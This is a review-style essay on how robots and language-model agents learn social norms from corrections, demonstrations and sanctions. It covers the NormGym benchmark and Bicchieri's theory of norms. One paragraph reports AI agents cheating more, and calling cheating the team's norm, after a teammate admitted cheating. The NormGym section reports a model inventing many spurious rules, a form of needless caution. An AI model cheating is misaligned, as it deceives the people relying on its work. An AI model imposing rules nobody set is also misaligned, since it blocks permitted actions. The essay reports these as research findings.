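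Outside a laboratory, the robot may have no feature for what the person cares about. If someone pushes the arm away from Casey's papers and the robot knows only about height and tilt, it will adjust those instead. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) presents a program that estimates how well each known feature explains a push. The estimates were close to zero when a push concerned something the robot had no feature for. A robot that learned equally from every push picked up significant unintended lessons.

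When someone steps in is informative too. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analyzed 876 corrections by 120 people. They assume only that a correction is better than what it replaced, since a person rescuing a bad movement may not show the ideal one. Comparing the corrected path with the planned one was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal. The robot's behavior before the intervention helped forecast corrections, on the assumption that the person's opinion of it fell as the intervention approached. Using both kinds of evidence worked well for inferring goals and for forecasting corrections.

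### "No", and "do this instead"

A bare "no" is less specific than a push or a spoken instruction. If a robot has four possible moves, hearing "no" after one of them leaves three, while hearing "go left" leaves one. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, combined instruction and feedback in one learner. An instruction makes the learner adjust its reward so that the instructed action becomes more likely. Praise or criticism is a positive or negative number, and the learner makes its latest action more or less likely in proportion to it.

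They tested this with simulated teachers on a 5×10 grid, where the robot had to reach a goal without entering prohibited rooms. The reward depended only on a cell's color, so criticism for entering a cell of one color made the robot less likely to enter any cell of that color. The designers' choice of features therefore determined which cells each correction affected. It also turned the prohibition into a penalty that a large enough reward could outweigh, like the penalty on the grass.

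The learner assumes that feedback concerns its latest step. When a teacher instead judged the robot's whole current policy by its long-term results, robots that gave weight to distant rewards reached the goal but often broke the rules, while those that gave weight mainly to immediate ones kept the rules but rarely reached the goal. When the teacher judged only the latest step and penalized immediate violations, robots that gave weight to distant rewards did well at both. When teaching combined instruction and evaluation, more instruction tended to reduce violations and more evaluation tended to increase success. The best compromise was about 70% instruction, though the proportions made only a modest difference.

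These teachers mixed the two signals at random, which people don't do. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), people taught a simulated robot how to behave in a healthcare setting, and 89.5% both instructed and evaluated it. They switched between the two depending on the task's difficulty, the robot's last action and its progress so far. A learner could use this pattern, since a teacher who only says "no" may think the robot already knows the right action. A follow-up to the grid study, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), let teachers say which rooms were acceptable instead of how to move through each one, and the robot learned faster.

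The table compares the evidence in four signals.

| Signal | What the learner changes | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A push on the arm | The reward weights, toward the pushed path | Which feature the person meant |
| "No" | The latest action becomes less likely | What to do instead, and whether the step or the whole plan was wrong |
| "Don't touch that" | One object becomes forbidden | The reason, and which other objects the ban covers |
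| "Don't touch other people's things" | The learner adds a logical rule, narrowed by known exceptions | Unstated exceptions, and whether others accept the rule |

Ho, Griffiths, Hadfield-Menell and others (2022) draw a related distinction between instructions, which tell an agent what policy its teacher wants, and descriptions, which tell it about the reward. Which is better depends on how much autonomy the agent has. An instruction about one cup is enough for a robot with a person beside it, but a robot left alone with unfamiliar cups needs a description of what makes a cup worth avoiding.

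### One correction, several rules

*CRAFT* (2026) describes a robot that learns household requirements. The paper uses "reach" to mean the set of situations to which a correction should apply. If the robot interprets the reach too narrowly, it repeats the mistake in a new scene, and if too broadly, it rules out acceptable actions.

Suppose someone stops a robot as it picks up Casey's red mug. The rule behind the correction might cover only this mug, all of Casey's things, anything someone owns, or all red things. The size principle doesn't help choose among these, because the robot chose the example itself.

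Actions to which nobody objects help the robot distinguish the four possibilities. Suppose all four start out equally probable and the person would object to a forbidden action 90% of the time. If the robot later picks up Casey's blue pen and hears nothing, "this mug" and "red things" rise from 0.25 to about 0.45 each, and the other two fall to about 0.05 each. But if the person had left the room, the silence would not be evidence. Tan and colleagues' robot recorded every uncorrected action as allowed, which was safe only because its simulated teacher saw everything.

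Why a person corrects the robot matters as much as how widely the correction applies. Losey and colleagues distinguish a robot that does its task incorrectly, for instance by holding coffee at an angle that will spill it, from one that ignores a personal preference, such as how high to carry the cup. An objection to moving Casey's mug could also come from a norm about property, from fear that hot tea will scald someone, or from a mistaken belief that the robot's job is only to clear plates. If the worry is safety, the objection should stop once the mug is empty. If it is a misunderstanding, it should stop once the robot explains its job. If it comes from a norm, other people should object too, whether a robot or a person takes the mug.

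Neither the weights learned from a push nor Tan and colleagues' rules record which of these reasons applied. A single teacher also can't show what a group expects. Hsiung and colleagues note that norms generally require community agreement but people often disagree, and suggest that a robot might ask them to resolve it.

### When to ask

Asking a question is worthwhile only if the answer could change what the robot does. *CATWAY* (2026) applies this principle in its test set for robots, which counts an instruction as ambiguous if it has at least two admissible readings that lead to different actions. Sources of ambiguity include several matching objects, an unspecified scope and an unknown preference.

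A question also takes up someone's time. If the robot's best guess is wrong with probability p, it should ask when p times the harm of a mistake exceeds the burden of the question. Suppose the robot is 95% sure. It should not ask if a mistake would be 10 times as bad as a question (0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is less than 1), but it should if a mistake would be 100 times as bad (0.05 × 100 = 5). The standards in *AmbiK* (2025), a set of ambiguous kitchen tasks, are similar. In *AmbiK*, a good robot always asks about preferences, because they vary unpredictably, but does not ask whether to wash vegetables for a salad. Obvious questions are more acceptable when they concern safety.

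*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) describes a program for robots that can't tell which of several similar objects a person means. The program chooses which attribute to ask about based on how well it separates the candidates and how easily a person can answer, since a hard question may get a wrong or uncertain reply. The same approach could determine how broadly a correction applies. For the red mug, asking whether the robot may move Casey's blue pen would eliminate two of the four rules, and a second question would decide between the remaining two.

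The person correcting the robot may also be mistaken. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) treats a user's correction as a claim that could be false, and its agent chooses between checking the world and questioning the speaker. A robot told that a cup is in the drawer can look, but no sensor can check who owns the cup, so Baxter would have had to ask somebody else.

### Remembering a correction

Tan and colleagues' robot keeps its rules in a database. Newer robots often rely on language models, which start each session with only the text someone gives them. The system in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) turns each spoken correction into a short written rule or a piece of code, and loads all these rules and code before it writes a new program for the robot.

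Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CarryOn*, tested how well such a memory lasts. A user told the robot how they liked their sandwiches, the researchers restarted the program, and the user then asked only for a sandwich. The robot chose all 24 steps correctly, and 20 of 24 after the user revised the preference. The sample is small, and if revising were no harder than remembering and the errors were independent, all four errors would fall in the revised condition about one time in 18. With two users' profiles in memory, the robot got 16 of 18 steps right when packing a bag for one of them. The planner also has to judge how long an instruction holds, storing lasting preferences and dropping temporary ones when the conversation ends.

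*TellOnce* (2026) found that coding agents sometimes repeated behavior a user had already corrected, even when they had access to the correction. Turning corrections into rules with a stated scope substantially reduced the repeats.

A model that rewrites its own notes can also reintroduce errors it has corrected. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's notes listed its location as the bathroom. The agent corrected them when it saw a kitchen, but the location was later wrong again. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) compared written summaries with a full history of where the robot had seen each object. The history helped the robot search. The summaries carried less information, and a model that could read the history did no better when it also wrote summaries. For norms, this suggests keeping the original corrections with the rule, as Tan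 and colleagues did, so that the robot can induce the rule again when the rule proves too broad.

Written rules can be too broad, which is a known problem. In *Learning to Forget* (2026), each time a user gives feedback, a language model revises a humanoid robot's rules about what to remember. The model is instructed not to invent overly general rules and to copy unrelated rules unchanged. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) adds that different stored lessons should expire under different conditions. For example, a new tool may invalidate what a robot learned about how hard to push, but not what it learned about the order of assembly. Similarly, a rule about Casey's mug should lapse if Casey gives the mug away, but the rule about other people's property should stay.

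A model might also appear to remember a household's rule when it is only following common custom. *LUDIUS* (2026) checked for this by reversing the household rules in 11 test episodes. Models succeeded under the reversed rules in 56 of the 57 cases where they had succeeded under the original ones. The rules were written in the models' instructions, so the models only had to follow them, not infer them from corrections.

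## A newcomer in an unfamiliar community: testing language models on unknown norms

A newcomer usually has no written list to follow, unlike the models that coped with reversed household rules. In NormGym, Li and colleagues put language models into a simulated community with an arbitrary, unstated norm.

### The café and its hidden norm

Six to ten agents move around a grid laid out as one of ten places, such as a café, a bank or a library. Each agent wears an orange, green or blue shirt that marks its social group. The tested model controls one agent, the newcomer, which has two goals in a fixed order, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. A path-planning program controls the others.

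An agent that breaks the norm can complete the move, but a red cross that everyone can see then appears on it for one step. The newcomer also loses 20 points for each violation, as much as it earns for both goals together. Because forbidden moves still work, the newcomer can't learn which moves are forbidden by checking which are possible.

The 50 norms are silly rules, like the one about hats, and fall into four families. The last three columns of the table give joint success, meaning the newcomer reached both goals without violating any norm.

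| Family | Example | What decides whether a move is allowed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12 norms) | Everyone must leave by the left door | Where the agent goes | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% |
| Procedure (11) | Nobody may move on two turns in a row | The agent's own past moves, or the clock | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% |
| Coordination (16) | The queue starts one step to the right, then runs straight away from the counter | Where the others are standing | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% |
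| Allocation (11) | Only one agent at a time may be in the marked zone | Who is using what, or which group the agent belongs to | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% |
| All 50 | | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% |

Before the test, the newcomer spends 200 steps in the café, where one of the other agents ignores the norm so that the newcomer can see violations. At every step the model writes down its current belief about the norm and how confident it is. Li and colleagues then give the model its last belief, which it can no longer revise, and test it in three new café episodes and three in a place it hasn't visited. The shortest route in each episode breaks the norm, so a newcomer can't comply by luck.

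### Finding a norm and following one

The strongest model, Claude Opus 5, reached 95.7% of its goals in the café but had a joint success rate of only 55.3%. It did nearly as well in unfamiliar places (51.3%), so what it had learned did not depend on the café's floor plan. Four smaller open models scored between 0% and 3.3%.

When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success rose from 44.0% to 90.7%. Of the 56 points it had been missing, about 47 came from not knowing the norm, and the rest came from failing to apply the norm even when told it. They ran this comparison only with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the split could be different for the other models.

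The ranking of the top two models is less certain than it looks in the table. Each model went through the 200 steps once per norm, and all the tests of that norm used the same belief. If those tests mostly succeed or fail together, each overall score has a standard error of about 7 points, and an 11-point lead could be due to chance.

The human score of 88% reflects the best performance on each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. If every person had a 41% chance of succeeding on any norm, at least one of four people would succeed 88% of the time. The score shows that people can solve most of the tests, which is all Li and colleagues use it for, but it doesn't show that a typical person would beat Claude Opus 5.

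Li and colleagues also trained an ordinary reinforcement learner on each norm for a million steps, 5,000 times as long as the language models had. Without penalties, it reached nearly all its goals in the café but broke the norms freely. With penalties, it chose to wait on about 55% of steps, and its joint success was 12.7% at best. It seems to have learned that moving was dangerous, but not which moves to avoid.

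### Learning mostly from one's own mistakes

Li and colleagues tracked how beliefs changed by having GPT-5.6 Sol score each one from 1 (an unrelated rule) to 7 (a paraphrase of the true norm). The stronger models improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then leveled off, although they kept breaking norms and being penalized.

A model's beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after another agent's violation, and hardly at all after other agents complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that nobody may move within six cells of an agent from a different group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without getting a cross, but the model kept its belief until it got a cross itself at step 96.

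In NormGym every violation gets a cross, so a single unpunished move was enough to refute the belief. Even a learner that expected lax enforcement should have dropped it. If the rule were real and the community punished only one violation in five, like the bystanders at the lawn, each such move would go unpunished with probability 0.8, and all 173 would go unpunished with probability 0.8¹⁷³, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The Bayesian newcomer in the orchard learned from compliance alone, but unlike the language models, it started with a list of possible norms.

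The test's design probably explains part of this pattern. At each step, the model receives text covering its last ten steps and up to five earlier ones on which it was penalized. The other agents' crosses appear only in the image, for one step, so a model that doesn't write down what happened to another agent loses the evidence. But this can't explain the run with the 173 moves. About three of them happened at every step, and the model could have noticed them by comparing the current image with the previous positions in its text.

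Most of the people who took the test said they had relied either on watching others or equally on watching others and on their own violations. A newcomer who learns only from its own penalties has to break each norm to learn it. That does little harm when the norm concerns which door to use, but a care robot shouldn't have to walk in on someone in the bathroom to learn about privacy.

### Extra rules and irrelevant habits

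Li and colleagues also split each model's final beliefs into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them. For Claude Opus 5, 43% of the rules were spurious, meaning they were neither part of the true norm nor implied by it. Another 29% only repeated the task instructions. In one case the model described a queue correctly, then added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of.

The model with so many false rules still scored best because joint success doesn't penalize unnecessary caution. A newcomer that avoids a harmless corner passes the test if it can still reach its goals.

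Models could also pass by copying whatever the others do. To check this, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. Nobody got a cross for departing from the habit. The model still succeeded every time on six norms but did worse on the other two, which banned the use of a particular door. In one, it mistook the pauses for evidence of rules about queuing and giving way, and missed the ban. Because the model had already mastered all eight norms, the test gives little evidence about harder ones.

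*Reading the Room* found much more copying. Its newcomer answers exam questions alongside two other agents, who share their reasoning only if its message follows their hidden norm, for example by including a certain symbol. Otherwise they reply "No response." A newcomer with only a memory of its last ten debates rarely learned the norm, even when it ran on a frontier model. Adding a separate step where a model edits the newcomer's message to fit the group helped a lot, but results varied widely between models and norms.

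The researchers then gave the two agents personal habits, which the group did not enforce. The models that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. Next, the researchers capped replies at 200 words and made the habits wordy, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The models still failed to pick out the norm, and their accuracy and norm-following dropped steeply. Preschool children, by contrast, copy pointless actions less often when copying has a downside for them.

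The two studies probably differ in part because their sanctions give the learner different information. A red cross marks one move, whereas "No response" rejects a whole message without indicating what was wrong with it. A newcomer who suspects that one of four features is required could still find the norm by leaving out one at a time. A refusal would show that the missing feature is required, and if leaving out each of the first three brings no refusal, the fourth must be the required one. *Reading the Room* suggests building systems that determine whether the group would have refused a message that lacked a particular behavior.

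### Whether training helps

Li and colleagues tried to make a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, better at learning norms. They trained it on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17, which came from the same families. They compared four exercises: picking the norm from a list, choosing a permitted move, judging whether another agent's move breaks the norm, and a mixture of the last two.

The model improved at the exercises themselves. For example, its accuracy at judging moves rose from 53.4%, little better than chance, to 79.9%. But training on that exercise alone left its joint success in the full test at 0%, the same as before. Training on the mixture worked best, raising joint success to 13.7%, or 7 of 51 episodes. Even then, the model's beliefs hardly changed when it saw what other agents did or what happened to them. It had learned to use this evidence when a question required it, but not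 when pursuing its own goals. These results come from one small model, so larger ones might gain more.

Li and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model in their study. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how the model performs in unfamiliar environments that an agent has to figure out by acting in them. Even a high score there would be weak evidence that the model can learn norms from other agents, because ARC-AGI-3 has no community to watch. It tests learning from one's own actions, which is what the models in NormGym were already best at.

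### A tidier world than a real one

NormGym sanctions every violation immediately and never sanctions an agent that hasn't broken the norm. Its one norm doesn't change, and nearly everyone obeys it. The instructions also tell the model that a red cross marks a violation of a social norm and that it must work out the norm, whereas someone in a real café would first have to suspect that one exists. Because these conditions are so easy, failure is strong evidence of a weakness, but success would not show that a model could infer norms among people.

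The findings about beliefs also depend on the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the models under test. Thirty people checked 300 of its scores and agreed with about 70% of them, but they had read the judge's score and reasons first, which makes agreement more likely. The joint success rates don't depend on the judge, because the simulator detects violations.

Replacing the scripted agents with language models would not necessarily make the community more lifelike. According to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), costly punishment raises contributions to a common pot in human groups, but it lowered them in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible. Contributions collapsed furthest among the models that punished most. A newcomer to such a group would see frequent punishment but very little compliance.

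### Norms in group chats

Some tests use conversation instead of a grid. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) placed a model in a group chat whose other members, also language models, followed a hidden norm and sanctioned the newcomer for breaking it. One such norm was to meet bad news with dark humor instead of sympathy. After a sanction, Claude Opus 4.7 backed down 84.3% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.7%, while four open models ranged from 57.6% to 71.9%. Models responded to direct criticism more often (80.4%) than to mocking imitation (61.4%). A model could back down just by apologizing, so these figures don't show that it had identified the norm.

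Jacniacki and Bilski also counted how often the others had demonstrated the norm before the newcomer first broke it. For the two strongest models, more demonstrations went with fewer later violations, with correlations of −0.33 and −0.24. The open models showed no clear relationship. Learning from others would explain the correlations, but so would differences between norms. If a norm suits a model's usual style, the model will first break it only after many demonstrations, and rarely afterwards. Usual style did matter, because models complied 99% of the time when the norm was informal address and only 64% when it was formal address.

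In *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026), a test without sanctions, the model reads a chat in which others follow a norm, such as answering bad news without offering comfort, and then writes one reply. With ordinary instructions, eight models followed the norm in an average of 33.2% of the 38 scenarios. When the instructions mentioned a possible repeated pattern or norm, the average rose to 46.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 36.8% to 84.2% and Claude Fable 5 from 47.4% to 81.6%, but GPT-5.5 barely changed and one model got worse.

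Gemini's gain may be somewhat inflated. Winiarek and colleagues had discarded scenarios that an earlier Gemini model already passed without demonstrations, which probably lowered Gemini's starting score, and another Gemini model was the judge. Still, the large gains show that some models can learn a norm from compliance alone when something prompts them to look for one. NormGym's instructions do mention a norm, so a missing hint can't explain the failures there. The chat norms may be easier because a model can already recognize a blunt reply and only has to infer that this group prefers it. The model also has access to the whole conversation.

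Models can also be too quick to see a norm. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) randomly assigned AI agents to teams in which the researchers controlled one teammate's message. When the teammate admitted to cheating, more agents cheated, and more of the cheaters said cheating was normal, often calling it the team's rule. When the teammate described the honest solution, fewer cheated. One teammate's admission is weak evidence of a norm, but the agents' statements alone can't show whether they had inferred one or were only justifying what they had done.

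## Sharing money when others expect it: what behavior cannot show, and whether a norm can be one person's reward

To tell whether the cheating agents had inferred a norm, an observer would need to know what acting on a norm involves. Bicchieri (2006) argues in "The Rules We Live By", the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, that people follow a social norm provided they hold certain expectations about one another.

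On her definition, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it applies to a type of situation and prefer to follow it as long as two conditions hold:

- They expect enough other people to follow it. Bicchieri calls this an empirical expectation.
- They believe that enough other people expect them to follow it, which is a normative expectation. Some people also need to believe that the others may reward or punish them.

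Bicchieri says that she would not ask for a salary based on her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority.

Her definition counts people who are willing to follow the rule, even if they aren't following it now. A norm can therefore exist where hardly anyone complies, either because people avoid the situations it covers, as the Ik did, or because they have stopped expecting one another to comply.

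### Which expectation moves people

The two expectations can conflict. In a corrupt city, people may agree that nobody should pay bribes but still expect everybody to pay them. In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) created such conflicts in the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much, if any, to give to another player. They shifted the dictators' expectations toward selfishness or fairness.

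When the expectations conflicted, dictators' beliefs about what other dictators did significantly predicted their own choices. Once the researchers controlled for those beliefs, dictators' beliefs about what other dictators thought right had no significant effect. This fits the definition, since a normative expectation without an empirical one should not be enough. Normative expectations may still matter, because hearing that most people think one ought to share may make a dictator expect more sharing, and controlling for the empirical expectation would hide that effect.

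A program that learned from verdicts, like those trained by ethicists, would therefore be a poor guide to what people in the corrupt city do.

More recent experiments suggest that people also differ in how much they depend on expectations. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports four series of online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the basic task, a participant moved a circle past a red traffic light to a finishing line. She began with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The rule in the instructions was to wait for green, but she could move on at once. She acted alone and anonymously, and breaking the rule hurt nobody.

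Even so, 70% of participants waited, giving up about half of their possible earnings. When the researchers first asked questions to check that participants understood this cost, 58% waited.

Gächter and colleagues explain compliance by respect for rules as such, incentives, expectations about others, and concern for others' welfare. Here the incentives favored breaking the rule and nobody else's welfare was at stake, so respect and expectations are the remaining explanations. To separate these, the researchers asked how people would act if different shares of other people followed the rule or disapproved of breaking it. The student newspaper The Boar, in *One in four people will always follow rules* (2025), reports that about one person in four follows rules regardless.

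If the same share applies to the basic task, unconditional followers made up roughly 36% to 43% of those who waited. A fixed reward for obeying rules would describe them well, but not the others, who would stop waiting under some beliefs about what other people do or think. *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule-Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that examples of rule-breaking lead to more of it. The researchers stated the rule in these experiments, so the results help explain why people comply, but not how they learn what the rule is.

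### Inferring "right" from "common"

According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), children and adults often conflate the two expectations, treating what is common as what is allowed or required. In one study, children aged 4 to 13 heard that members of a group commonly listen to a certain kind of music. They then disapproved of a member who listened to something else, giving explanations such as "that's not allowed". Adults in 30 European countries rated acts such as casual sex or paying cash to avoid tax on how common and how justifiable they were, and the two ratings rose together.

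The survey result alone could instead arise because people do more of what they think is justifiable. The music study is harder to explain that way, since the children learned only that the music was common.

If enough people make this inference and disapprove of people who don't follow a habit, they can turn the habit into a norm, much as the three learners in the orchard came to agree on not moving while facing east.

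### Evidence beyond the usual behavior

One way to distinguish a norm from a regularity is by how people react when someone departs from the pattern. Bicchieri observes that people in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect one another to do so. Someone without a coat would surprise them but not let them down. Guilt and resentment presuppose expectations that people regard as legitimate. It is reasonable to resent a seller who should have known that a computer was faulty, but it makes no sense to resent the computer.

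Apologies and excuses are evidence of a norm for the same reason. People who break expectations they consider reasonable feel a need to justify themselves, whereas nobody needs to justify wearing a light jacket. An apology is ambiguous, because people also apologize to avoid trouble or because they have hurt someone by accident. It is stronger evidence when the act did no harm and the person could easily have said nothing.

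How people act when nobody is watching identifies those who comply only out of fear of sanctions. It is less helpful in distinguishing people who accept a norm from people who would have acted that way anyway, since both keep acting that way when alone, as many did at the red light. Such behavior is also hard to observe, so observers often have to rely on traces, which can mislead. In Bicchieri's example, few teenage pregnancies may suggest that people obey a norm against premarital sex, but contraception would produce the same figures.

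The most direct way to test whether expectations drive sharing is to change them. If people stop sharing when they learn that others have stopped, a fixed habit or a fixed concern for the recipient can't be the whole explanation. But observers seldom control what people expect, and when asked, people can be wrong about what others would do. In the early 1970s, all the landlords interviewed in Oregon said they would rent to an unmarried couple, yet they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Such mistaken beliefs can keep a norm going after most people have privately given it up.

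People may also be wrong about why they act as they do. Psychologists found that people were less likely to help someone in distress when there were more bystanders, but the participants were unaware that the other bystanders had affected them. People asked why they complied may therefore give a plausible but wrong explanation.

### Dividing ten

Suppose Dana receives 10 and can either keep it all or split it equally with Eli. Her utility is her own money minus k times the amount by which Eli's share falls short of 5. The penalty applies only when she expects people to share and believes they think she should. When both are true, her utility is 10 − 5k if she keeps everything and 5 if she splits the money, so she shares if k is above 1.

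This is a simple case of the norm-based utility in an appendix to *The Rules We Live By*. A player's utility there is their payoff minus k times the largest loss that any breach of the norm causes to someone other than the person who committed it. In Bicchieri's example, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate, and one who cheats a cooperator earns 4 and leaves the other with nothing. The victim loses 2, so cheating is worth 4 − 2k, which is less than the 2 from cooperating when k is above 1. If k is above 1 for both players, each wants to do whatever the other does, whereas without the penalty each gains by cheating.

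Suppose an observer who knows nothing about the norm sees Dana share, and assumes that her reward is her own money plus w times Eli's. Keeping everything is worth 10 and sharing is worth 5 + 5w, so the observer infers that w is at least 1, meaning that Dana values Eli's money at least as much as her own.

If k is 2 and Dana makes noisy choices with α = 1, she shares 99% of the time, and the observer's best estimate is w = 2. The estimate of w always equals k here, because sharing beats keeping by 5k − 5 on one account and by 5w − 5 on the other. The observer cannot tell the two accounts apart by watching more of the same choice. The next table shows what happens when the circumstances change.

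| Situation | What Dana does (k = 2) | What the observer predicts (w = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| She expects sharing and believes others expect it of her | Splits the money 99% of the time | Splits it 99% of the time |
| The expectations have gone | Splits it under 1% of the time | Splits it 99% of the time |
| She must take 8 and leave Eli 2, or the reverse | Almost always takes 8 | Almost always takes 2 |
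| She joins a group whose norm is to give 3, and may give 0, 3 or 5 | Gives 3 in 84% of cases | Gives 5 in 88% of cases |

The row with 8 and 2 follows a test that Bicchieri proposes for telling benevolence from norm-following. People who usually cooperate have to choose between exploiting someone and letting that person exploit them. A benevolent person should prefer to be exploited, if the loss is not too large. Someone who only follows a norm of cooperation has no reason to prefer that. In Dana's case an equal split is unavailable, so the calculation assumes that the norm doesn't apply.

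A more sophisticated reward for money would not solve the observer's problem. Suppose the observer decides that Dana dislikes inequality and subtracts β times the difference between the two shares from her reward. Keeping everything is then worth 10 − 10β, so a β above 0.5 explains why she shares. But this reward, like any other that explains her sharing only by who gets how much, also predicts that she will go on sharing after others stop expecting it.

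To separate k from w, the observer has to see what Dana does under different beliefs. If she thinks the norm is in force with probability p and weights the penalty by p, she shares when p × k is above 1. If she begins to share once p passes 0.5, then k is 2. To an observer who ignored her beliefs, her affection for Eli would seem to change with what she heard about other people's generosity.

### Why a norm is not one person's reward

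The example supports the more general claim that a norm is not any one person's reward. One reason is that its content is shared. Dana's sensitivity k may differ from other people's, but the number 5 is the same for everyone in the group. A learner that fits a separate reward to each person would represent a hundred people who split equally as having a hundred separate tastes that happen to agree.

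*A Theory of Injunctive Norms* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2020) derives the content of a norm from everyone's utilities. An outcome is more appropriate the less total dissatisfaction it causes, and each person's dissatisfaction depends on the better outcomes they could have had. Suppose Dana has 10 dollars and can give Eli any whole number of them, and each person's dissatisfaction is the sum of the amounts by which outcomes better for that person exceed the one chosen. If Dana keeps everything, Dana's dissatisfaction is 0 and Eli's is 55. If they split the money equally, each person's dissatisfaction is 15. The total of 30 is the lowest possible, so the equal split is the most appropriate outcome. Calculating this norm requires Eli's utility as well as Dana's.

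Another reason is that norms coordinate people without changing what they want. *Social norms as choreography* (Gintis, 2010) uses a contest over territory to explain property. Suppose two people want a plot worth 6, and each can fight or back down. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning 6 or losing 10 from injury, which averages −2. If both back down, they average 3. If they can't condition their choices on anything, the only symmetric equilibrium is for each to fight with probability 0.6, and they average 1.2.

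Adding a norm that whoever arrived first fights and the latecomer backs down raises the average to 3, because each person arrives first half the time. Nobody gains by ignoring the norm, because someone who always fights averages 2 and someone who always backs down averages 1.5. Gintis calls such a norm a choreographer, because it assigns each person an action based on a signal that everyone can see. Game theorists call the result a correlated equilibrium, in which each person does best by following the signal as long as the others follow it too.

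Each of these people values the plot at 6 and the injury at −10, whether or not she finds the plot first. Only her expectation of what the other person will do changes with her role, but an observer who tracked her might conclude that she values a plot more when she finds it first. The signal doesn't need any meaning of its own. Morsky and Akçay, in *Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria*, model norms as beliefs about events with no inherent meaning, and show how competition between such beliefs can produce self-enforcing norms.

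This argument works best when compliance costs nothing. Gintis concedes that costly compliance requires a personal predisposition to follow the norm, and gives the example of police officers who must decide whether to report a crime. Suppose an accurate report earns an officer 5, and filing it costs up to 8, for example because the offender has offered a bribe. A purely selfish officer will report only when the cost is 5 or less. If a police culture of honesty makes following the norm worth another 4 to the officer, the officer will always report. The officer must therefore value honesty personally, even though the norm determines what counts as honest.

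People also follow norms they don't want. Bicchieri writes that many Muslim women may find the veil unpleasant and not think women ought to wear it. If each believes the others expect it of her, they may all wear it, and each may take the others' compliance as a sign of religious conviction. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A reward learner would infer that these women like wearing veils.

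The clearest case is a person whose k is zero. Suppose he keeps all 10 while everyone else in the group shares. His reward doesn't reflect the norm at all, but the others still think the norm applies to him and resent what he did.

### Putting the expectations into the reward

Defenders of rewards can reply that the observer left something out of the state, as with the care robot that needed to remember consent. If the state records whether Dana expects sharing and believes others expect it of her, an ordinary reward can make sharing best in one case and keeping best in the other. This solves the prediction problem in the example, but the learner then has to know what Dana believes about other people's beliefs, which it cannot observe directly. And if it has only seen her when sharing was expected, it has no evidence of what she does when sharing is not expected.

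Dana's beliefs also change for reasons outside her control. Whether she expects others to share depends on what they do, which depends on what they expect of her. In a model of Dana alone, these changes appear as part of the environment, like the weather. If the group's habits shift, the learner must relearn how her beliefs change, even though her reward is the same.

A violation cost, which Bicchieri's utility and the norm-augmented reward in the orchard both use, is a more specific reply. The orchard's penalty is fixed, but Dana's grows with Eli's loss, so if k is above 1 she will split 10,000 as readily as 10. But if half of anything she gives is lost on the way, handing over 5 leaves Eli with only 2.5, and she will do it only if k is above 2.

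A reward that includes a penalty for violating a norm requires a definition of a violation. In Bicchieri's formula, a separate function N provides it by mapping what the other players do to what this player ought to do. The reward can represent how much Dana minds breaking the norm, but N has to come from somewhere else.

A third reply comes from psychological game theory, which lets a player's payoff depend directly on beliefs, including second-order beliefs about what other people believe. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe normative expectations as second-order beliefs. They note that some theories of social preferences can already represent a player who is fair if she believes the others will be.

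One model in this family is guilt aversion, in which people dislike giving someone less than that person expected. *Facing expectations* concludes that people dislike disappointing others, and discusses guilt aversion and the desire for social esteem as possible models. If Dana believes Eli expects 5, and she minds each unit of disappointment twice as much as she values a unit of money, guilt aversion makes her split the money just as the norm does.

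Suppose instead that Eli tells her he expects 8, and she can give any amount. A guilt-averse Dana gives 8, because each unit she keeps back is worth 1 to her but adds 2 in guilt. A norm-following Dana gives 5 and thinks Eli is being greedy. Bicchieri similarly argues that someone surrounded by liars who demand the truth from him will probably consider the demand illegitimate and feel no guilt about lying. To handle such cases, the guilt model needs a rule for which expectations count, and writing that rule requires knowing the norm.

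These replies show that rewards can represent norm-guided choice, provided that someone can choose what the rewards depend on. But this loses much of what made rewards attractive. Ramachandran and Amir recommended rewards as a short description that carries over when the surroundings change. Dana's reward carries over to the group that gives 3 only if someone replaces the 5 and updates her beliefs. Only k belongs to Dana, while the amount belongs to the group and the expectations depend on the situation. A learner that estimates these three separately can use its observations of one person to predict another, which a learner with a single number for Dana's generosity cannot do.

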